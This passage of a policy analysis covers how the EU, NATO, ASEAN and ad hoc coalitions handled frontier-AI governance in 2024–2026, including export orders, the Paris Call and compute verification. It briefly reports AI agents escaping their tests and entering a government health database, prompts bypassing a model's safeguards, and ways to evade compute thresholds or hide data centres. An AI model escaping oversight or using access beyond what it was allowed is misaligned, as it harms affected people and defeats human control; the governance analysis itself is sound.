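Most of the pressure in the 2024 text is to use AI. NATO should do so "as soon as possible", where applicable, and allies should make commitments to integrate it through the NATO Defence Planning Process. In this process, NATO assigns each ally targets for the forces it should provide and reviews its progress. The process relaxes the consensus rule, since an ally cannot block its own targets if the others agree on them. An ally that falls behind on adoption can therefore expect questions from the others, but no similar review covers the responsible-use principles.

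NATO's Innovation Fund, backed by 24 allies, has €1 billion to invest in start-ups, including AI companies. This money also goes to developing technology and does not pay for checks on how allies use it.

### Who gets the most capable models?

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but, because of the model's hacking ability, offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it. European governments worried because the model had found flaws in systems that their banks and public services used, and they could not see the findings.

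The EU tried several kinds of pressure. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. The Commission said it would obtain access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In early June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA use a newer version, Mythos 5.

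Days later, the US Department of Commerce stepped in after researchers showed that certain prompts could bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, a less powerful Anthropic model on general sale. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an older preview of Mythos while ENISA lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

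On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July. The department kept the power to withdraw access again.

American officials had a real security concern, but the evidence that their order addressed it is weak. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, though the company had an interest in that result. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a buyer cut off from the American model might find a substitute. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions, arguing that they weakened collective defence.

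Allies also had no clear way to earn access. Under the American licence exception for quantum computers, a government can see which controls it must adopt to be exempt from licensing. But Commerce did not publish its order to Anthropic, and officials were deciding case by case which models companies could release and to whom. In June they made OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

NATO leaders met in Ankara a week after Fable 5 returned. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) contains one phrase on AI, that allies are "adopting powerful AI models", in a sentence that also mentions a shared military cloud. It does not specify which allies can obtain those models, who decides, or whether a government must warn the others before cutting off their access. It also does not mention the six principles or testing.

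The omission is weaker evidence of deadlock than it looks, because the declaration dropped many other subjects too. It has only six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024, according to DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). Still, any sentence promising allies access would have needed US consent, and the United States gains from keeping the decision to itself. Before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, had said that NATO needed to adapt because AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape". The allies could all agree with her and still disagree about who should hold the tools.

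Access has improved since then, mostly through arrangements with companies. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, and it got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said whether the threat of the EU's new powers led to ENISA's access to Mythos 5, or which configuration it received.

In November, OpenAI disclosed that NATO's communications agency was providing the alliance's core institutions with its cyber models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The company has also given ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland access. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have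 fixes, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). These arrangements help the agencies, but they depend on contracts with American companies and do not stop the US government from issuing another order like June's.

The German Marshall Fund commentary proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI where governments could settle such disputes early. It is right that allies have something to offer in return, because Dutch, German, Japanese and South Korean companies supply equipment and chips that American developers need. But several of these countries' governments are already resisting American pressure over the same equipment, so they may not want to link it to talks on frontier AI.

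### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore in February 2024. It is a voluntary handbook for organisations that develop or use AI for commercial, non-military purposes. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security, privacy and human-centredness. It also advises governments on matters such as training workers and supporting research.

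The practical part draws heavily on a framework Singapore had published for its own companies. A company first considers how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then decides how closely people should supervise it. A shop might let software recommend products on its own, while a hospital should use software only for advice and leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. For cases in between, a person can watch the system and step in when something goes wrong.

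The guide dealt mainly with older kinds of AI, which sort, predict or recommend. In January 2025 the ministers added a volume on generative AI, covering risks such as false answers, deepfakes and leaks of confidential information. It recommends, among other things, that developers test their models, report incidents and help users identify content made by AI. Like the guide, it closely follows a Singaporean framework.

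Neither volume of ASEAN's advice sets a computing threshold or requires companies to test a model before releasing it, and nobody reports to ASEAN on whether companies follow the advice. ASEAN had similarly adopted a text that someone else had finished when it agreed to the cyber norms. This time the text came from a member, so other governments could more easily ask how it had worked in practice. They could accept it without changing their laws, and their approaches have since diverged. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, while Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary frameworks.

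### The safety network and the Manila partnerships

Malaysia proposed an ASEAN AI safety network while it chaired the organisation in 2025, and ASEAN's leaders backed it that October. The network is supposed to connect the region's researchers and officials who work on AI risks. It cannot demand access to a model or require a member to test one. Most members also have little AI safety work to connect. Singapore was the only ASEAN country in the international group of AI safety institutes that governments formed in 2024, so the network's early work will probably depend on Singapore, Malaysia and outside partners.

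At the November 2026 summit in Manila, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership to look for ways to address emerging AI vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) mentions no staff, budget or timetable for it.

A day earlier Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced a digital cooperation package to develop AI safety standards, lower barriers to digital trade and train workers. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) described his remarks as "short on detail" about funding and implementation. The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require companies to let independent bodies test their models. If it becomes law, ASEAN governments could ask to see the test results, which would cost them much less than building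 laboratories. But the Australian parliament has not yet passed the standards that Albanese was promoting.

Singapore was already paying for its cyber training before ministers decided on the norms. Japan and Australia, by contrast, have so far announced the cooperation but left most of the practical details for later.

### Why did they agree on such different things?

| Agreement | Subject | Legal weight | Who checks |
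|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Models on the EU market | Binding law | The Commission, which can fine companies |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | How to meet the Act's duties | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show compliance | The Commission's AI Office |
| NATO AI strategies, 2021 and 2024 | Members' military use of AI | Political commitment | Each ally checks its own conduct; NATO reviews progress on force targets |
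| Ankara declaration, 2026 | Adopting powerful models | Political declaration | Nobody |
| ASEAN guides, 2024 and 2025 | Civilian AI, mainly in companies | Voluntary | Nobody |
| ASEAN safety network and Manila partnerships | Research, standards and training | Political commitment | The governments taking part |

Most EU members have no company near the frontier, so strict rules for the largest models put little burden on their industries. The objections came from the countries with foundation-model companies to protect, and the two-tier deal met part of their concern. The EU's market is also large enough that American developers would rather comply than leave. Because the Act applies in every member state, no government has to fear that a neighbour will attract companies by offering weaker rules.

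NATO's members have a more lopsided relationship, because the United States is home to the companies that make the leading models and the other allies want to use them. All the allies want stronger armed forces, so they could agree to adopt AI quickly. But the United States has little reason to let the others restrict its models or decide who gets them, and it can refuse any text that would do so.

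ASEAN governments mostly buy AI or host the data centres that run it. They want investment, trained workers and good relations with both American and Chinese suppliers. A guide helps governments without their own experts, and it offends none of those suppliers.

Members' interests do not fully explain their positions. ASEAN's members have not accepted strict rules as Denmark and Portugal did, even though they too have no frontier developers to protect. ASEAN has no common regulator or court that could make a foreign company comply, and a member that acted alone might lose a data centre to a neighbour. The voting rules also differ. France, Germany and Italy had to bargain in 2023 because they were one government short of being able to block the EU's text, whereas any single member can block a text in ASEAN or NATO.

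## What have governments agreed about frontier AI across the blocs?

The three blocs have no common position on controlling frontier AI worldwide, so leaders who want wider rules have collected signatures from individual governments. They produced two political declarations in 2026. Finland and Norway launched one in September, and France hosted the other in November. The United States and China signed neither, but they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements is legally binding.

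### Four summits

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. They acknowledged "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control, as Computer Weekly reported. They promised only to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again.

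In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed a declaration on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The leaders backed the new government-supported institutes that study and test AI models and, according to the text published by the UK government, called for them to build networks and share good practice. A day later, ministers from a larger group, again without China, agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but the leaders there adopted no thresholds.

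Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, made separate promises at Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The record on these promises is mixed. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not, and xAI had published only a draft. It is harder to tell whether companies followed their frameworks, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published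 detailed safety results. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

About 60 governments and international bodies, including China and India, signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. It dealt more with inclusion and sustainability than with dangerous models. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

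A year later, in New Delhi, the American position had hardened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. Speaking before the leaders were due to issue a statement of their shared vision, he argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the technology's benefits.

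### The Call for Control

The September initiative began with warnings from inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly criticised the speed of development. NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had reported losing control of their products. He had already been discussing the matter with colleagues in other countries.

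On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries had signed it, as had Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The list remains open to other leaders.

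The signatories made three requests:

| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks |
| Governments and regional organisations | Develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
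| UN members | Build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |

The word "mandatory" is stronger than the commitments in the text. A company can require tests of itself, but only a government can force an unwilling company to run them, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring tests. The request to UN members is the most ambitious, since no international body now checks frontier models, but it is only a request to "explore" creating one. The request also relies on thresholds of the kind ministers had promised to identify in 2024.

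Most of these governments gave up little by signing, because few of them have a company near the frontier. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the Call is shallow, but it was meant to create pressure for a later agreement. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb describes a choice between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and argues for cooperating. Støre adds that development must go no faster than people's ability to keep control of it. The request on access to expertise also offered something to countries without AI companies, which may have helped bring in Kenya and South Africa.

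### The Security Council meeting

Two days later the UN Security Council discussed the same risks. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should take up the subject because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

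The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models.

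These executives have a commercial interest in common rules, which would stop rivals from gaining by skipping safety work. Altman's stated reason, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), was that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". He wants a single set of global standards and plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

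Kratsios told the Council, on behalf of the United States, that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to build new global structures. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". He also said Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. But three months earlier the US Commerce Department had cut all foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, so the allies had reason to ask what conditions would apply.

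China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, with a larger voice for developing countries and a framework based on broad consensus. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu opposed exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and encouraged countries to share open-source technology. He also invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body in Shanghai that China initiated.

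In the BNN Bloomberg report, Reuters described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. This description fits the American position better than the Chinese one. Fu supported a global framework but also defended each country's right to choose AI products according to its needs and "market rules", and he did not offer to let anyone inspect Chinese models. Russia's deputy ambassador said more bluntly that each state should decide its own controls on AI (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

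The meeting was a briefing, and the Council did not vote on a text. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution, and the positions they took that day leave little room for one that creates inspections.

### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China found something they could agree on by keeping its scope narrow. On Sunday 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. Leaders at Bonn in 1978 had reached a deal by linking several issues, but here keeping the issues separate probably helped, because neither government had to make concessions on chips to get the warnings.

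President Trump and President Xi agreed to the system when they met at the White House that month. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said there that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent said the purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might think the US government was responsible. The cyber cases show that investigators can need months to identify an attacker. A quick warning from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating in the meantime. For this to work, each government must believe the other's warnings, but it doesn't need to trust the other's AI policy.

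The government sending an alert faces obstacles too. It has to admit to its main rival that one of its companies has lost control of a system, and it may reveal a weakness the rival can exploit. It can warn only about incidents it knows of, so it depends on companies to report them promptly.

On 10 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what would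 happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the dialogue met in Shenzhen as planned.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Both governments and companies signed the resulting declaration, which the Élysée reproduces in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and the official list of signatories.

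The declaration is voluntary, so a "duty" in the table below is an unqualified promise, not a legal obligation. A "conditional duty" applies only as far as the signatory thinks appropriate, or lets the signatory decide what it covers. In a "recognition", the signatories agree that something matters but don't promise to do it.

| Who | What | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Duty |
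| Everyone | Strengthen technical cooperation | Duty |
| Everyone | Publish "non-sensitive" evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Conditional duty |
| Everyone | All those involved in AI are responsible and accountable according to their role | Recognition |
| Everyone | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight and with independent evaluation | Duty |
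| Governments | Laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Recognition |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Duty |
| Developers | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | Conditional duty |
| Developers | Put in place ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Duty |
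| Developers | Removing a model's safeguards is a risk to address while keeping the benefits of open models | Recognition |
| Developers | Continuous risk management, internal attack tests and protected reporting lines are important | Recognition |
| Developers | Work on a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight | Duty |
| Everyone | Share information and develop reporting and early warning systems | Duty |
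| Everyone | It would be valuable to classify incidents alike and report serious ones promptly | Recognition |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Duty |

Eight of the fifteen clauses impose duties, but most of these are broad. For example, a government could fulfil its promise to strengthen technical cooperation by sending an official to one more meeting.

The signatories are "committed to information sharing" on incidents, but on what they would share and how quickly, they only "recognize the value" of doing so. They also leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism "would help". A company that has just lost control of a model can therefore choose not to report it without clearly breaking its commitment.

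The clauses on independent testing do not fit together well. All signatories promise to comply with national safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent" evaluation by outsiders. Further down, developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A developer can cite this weaker wording to turn an evaluator away. The promise on national standards also applies only where a country has them. The three largest signatory companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American, and their government did not sign.

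The shutdown clause is the most useful for accidents like the summer's escapes from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to have a way to stop a model during testing. The clause's phrase "within their control" presumably excludes models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The whistleblower clause is the governments' clearest promise, and outsiders could check it by asking each government where an employee should report concerns.

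### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories set no shared risk limits or deadlines and named no one to check whether they keep their promises.

The comparison with Seoul supports CeSIA's argument. Companies there promised to publish a specific document by a set date, so outsiders could count how many had done it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but its signatories did not repeat this second promise or say whether companies had kept it. A company could sign in Paris without having finished what it promised in Seoul, and Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, is one of the nine companies on the official list.

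Macron argued that everyone had to act together and said he had obtained commitments from all participants on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. His description of the evaluation commitment is stronger than the declaration they signed. The signatories make a more modest case in the declaration, describing it as a foundation and arguing that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

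That defence has some merit. Britain signed this time, after refusing to sign in Paris in 2025. American companies accepted commitments that their government would not make, and Bessent joined the discussion although the United States did not sign. Three days later, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the foundation is worth something only if the signatories add dates and a way of checking. Unlike the EU's code of practice, the Paris Call is not backed by a law with fines.

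### How the blocs split

The official list names nine heads of state or government, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's report listed six countries and ten companies. It left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and included the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the official list.

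No declaration has come close to covering a whole bloc. The table shows who signed the declarations of the two safety summits and the two texts of 2026. The signatories listed for the Call for Control are those as of 21 September.

| Text | EU members | NATO members | ASEAN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore |
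| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | France, Germany, Italy | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye | Singapore |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Finland, France, Netherlands | Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | None |

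The EU also signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and von der Leyen signed the Call for Control. Her signature does not commit the EU's 27 governments. No EU institution is on the list for the Paris Call.

The way leaders gathered the signatures explains part of the split. Støre and Stubb published their text within days of the warnings that had alarmed Støre, with the signatures they had by then. They did not need agreement from all 27 EU governments or all 32 NATO allies, so they did not have to persuade reluctant governments, and none could veto the text. Some leaders may not have been asked in time, so a missing name is weaker evidence of opposition than a veto would be. Invitations also shaped the earlier lists, because Britain and South Korea chose their guests.

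Some governments may have stayed out because of what the texts say. France, Britain and Japan did not sign the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release and raises the idea of an international institution. All three signed the Paris Call, in which developers support outside testing "where appropriate" and governments rely on existing networks. France and Britain may also have wanted to protect AI developers at home, since Mistral is French and Google's main AI laboratory is in London. But Canada, home of the developer Cohere, signed both texts, and Germany signed only the Call for Control. Barrot had also told the Security Council that the UN should build a global mechanism for governing AI, so France is unlikely to have objected to the idea of an institution.

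Competition for leadership fits the French and British cases at least as well. Macron had his own declaration to launch, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement through the G20. A government that wants to host the main negotiation has little reason to sign another government's draft first. But neither the French nor the British government has given this as its reason.

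Black Forest Labs of Germany and Domyn of Italy signed the Paris Call, but their home governments did not. Signing can reassure a company's customers and regulators, but a government that signs also signals its position to the United States.

The American refusal rules out a joint NATO text, but eleven allies signed the Call for Control in their own names. Several of them, including Estonia and Latvia, were evidently willing to disagree with Washington about AI in a declaration even though they depend heavily on American protection. They might be less willing to back a rule that American companies had to obey.

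ASEAN is nearly absent, and even Singapore did not sign the Paris Call. The reasons are probably the same ones that lead ASEAN to prefer voluntary guides. Its members have limited capacity and want to stay on good terms with both American and Chinese suppliers. Fu's warning about "small circles" gives them another reason to be careful, since Beijing might treat a signature as taking sides.

The split matters least inside the EU, where the AI Act applies whether or not a government signed either declaration. A NATO ally or ASEAN member outside the EU that signed neither declaration has no common rule on the safety of frontier models.

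## Which of these methods would work for frontier AI?

Governments used seven main methods to reach their agreements on cyberattacks, exports and biotechnology. Each depended on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a rule that leaves out either country misses much of the danger. A finished model is also a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

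### Shared evidence before politics

EU governments assessed 5G risks together before they discussed remedies, but they had no shared assessment of most cyberattacks. To assess a risk together, governments need a common way to measure it and experts with enough access to do so.

Governments have begun to cooperate on testing AI models. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set up a network of AI safety institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now focus on how to test models rather than on what to do about the results.

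*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. An evaluator should first define exactly what a test measures. A test no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top, and a model that saw the questions in training may score too high. The evaluator should mark every model's answers in the same way but may adapt the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable.

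The guide doesn't cover tests of agents (models that act on their own using software tools), tests of safeguards, or how to interpret results. Leaving out agents is a serious gap because the models that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026 were acting as agents. The members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

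CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for AI standards, announced that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The US government evidently accepts common testing methods even though it rejects common limits on development. China is not a member of the network, but Chinese scientists take part in a separate exchange that Singapore organised for the second time in May 2026. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists people from Huawei and Fudan University beside one from Japan's AI Safety Institute.

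Governments can therefore reuse this method more easily than any of the others, but shared evidence does not commit them to act, as the uneven use of the 5G toolbox showed. NAAIMES cannot pause the development of a dangerous model, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give a network of institutes that power.

### Adopting a text agreed elsewhere

ASEAN's ministers could accept the UN's cyber norms in full because the United States and China had already endorsed the text. No text that limits frontier AI has both countries' backing. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but its signatories promised little more than joint study.

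Technical texts are more promising, because institutes already borrow them from one another. The NAAIMES guide builds on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency, and refers readers to a Singaporean handbook for more detail. ASEAN's ministers could endorse the guide much as they endorsed the UN norms, and Singapore, as a member of the network, could explain it to the other ASEAN members.

A government can accept a testing method without promising to test anything, so the endorsement would be easy to give but would change little at first. It would matter more if ministries that buy AI then required suppliers to provide results from that method.

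### Technical lists with thresholds

The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group let exporting countries refuse to export the same goods even when they disagree about much else. Such a list works best when officials can recognise an item by its physical features, few suppliers make it, and a buyer cannot make more of it from a single sample.

Advanced chips and chipmaking machines meet these conditions well. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

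Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, do not meet these conditions. An employee or a thief can copy them and send them abroad without going through customs, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. Once a company publishes weights, no government can recall them. The Wassenaar lists cover some software but exempt anything already in the public domain. The closest thing to weights on the older lists is a vial of bacteria, because a laboratory can grow more from it, but someone still has to carry or ship the vial.

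Officials can control a model as long as one company keeps it on its own computers. Anthropic could obey the American order of June 2026 because its customers used the models over the internet and held no copies. This is closer to Dutch control of ASML's EUV machines, which needed only one government's consent, than to a shared list.

Instead of listing models one by one, an agreement could set a threshold on the computation used to train them. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations is easy to copy into another text, but experts disagree about the right number. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research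 Institute in California, has the lowest ceiling. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs.

Regulators also rely on companies to report how much computation they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways to stay under a threshold, such as splitting the training among several sites or training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation).

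### Leaving enforcement to each state

Members of the export control groups apply the common lists at home, so they do not need foreign inspectors. This works only if each government is able and willing to supervise its own companies, and expects the other members to notice if it fails to do so.

Only a few governments host a frontier developer, so a handful of regulators could cover most of the field. Persuading those governments to regulate is harder, because the American government regards many safety rules as a threat to its lead. In the Toshiba case, Japanese officials accepted false denials when only an exporter's reputation was at stake. Officials checking a company that their government sees as vital to national power would have stronger reasons not to look closely, so much would depend on what other governments could find out for themselves.

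### What could other governments check?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), other states need to know that a country's declared computing is what the country claims it is, and that the country has no large undeclared computing sites.

| Claim | Who could check it | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre above 10 megawatts exists | Any state with satellite images | Mostly, unless its owner hides it |
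| A given company owns certain chips | Chipmakers and exporting governments | For more than three-quarters of AI chips |
| A training run used the computation reported | Inspectors, or devices attached to the chips | Only with constant physical access; the devices are at an early stage |
| A model scored as reported in a test | An evaluation institute with access to the model | Yes, though the model may not show all it can do |
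| No small or hidden site is training a model | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Not reliably |
| People use downloaded weights safely | Nobody | No |

At a declared site, inspectors want to see which code and data the chips processed, and the owner wants to keep both secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for inspectors to check the processing without seeing the code or data. Equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that can be used to check the data but does not reveal them. The owner later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. A computer there confirms that the data match the string, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives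 a design for a device that would record the traffic for this purpose, but does not deal with undeclared sites.

Until engineers have built such devices and tried to defeat them, people would have to do most of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. That is technically plausible, but the United States rejected visits to its laboratories under the biological weapons protocol, and AI companies' secrets are at least as valuable. Whistleblower programmes are simpler to set up, but Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

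Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Researchers usually measure their size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more, but that a determined state might hide a site of up to 100,000.

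If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, which is a reasonable estimate, a site with 10,000 of them reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A site with 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, reaches Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ in the same time. A lower ceiling is therefore safer in principle but harder to check. To address this, they would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

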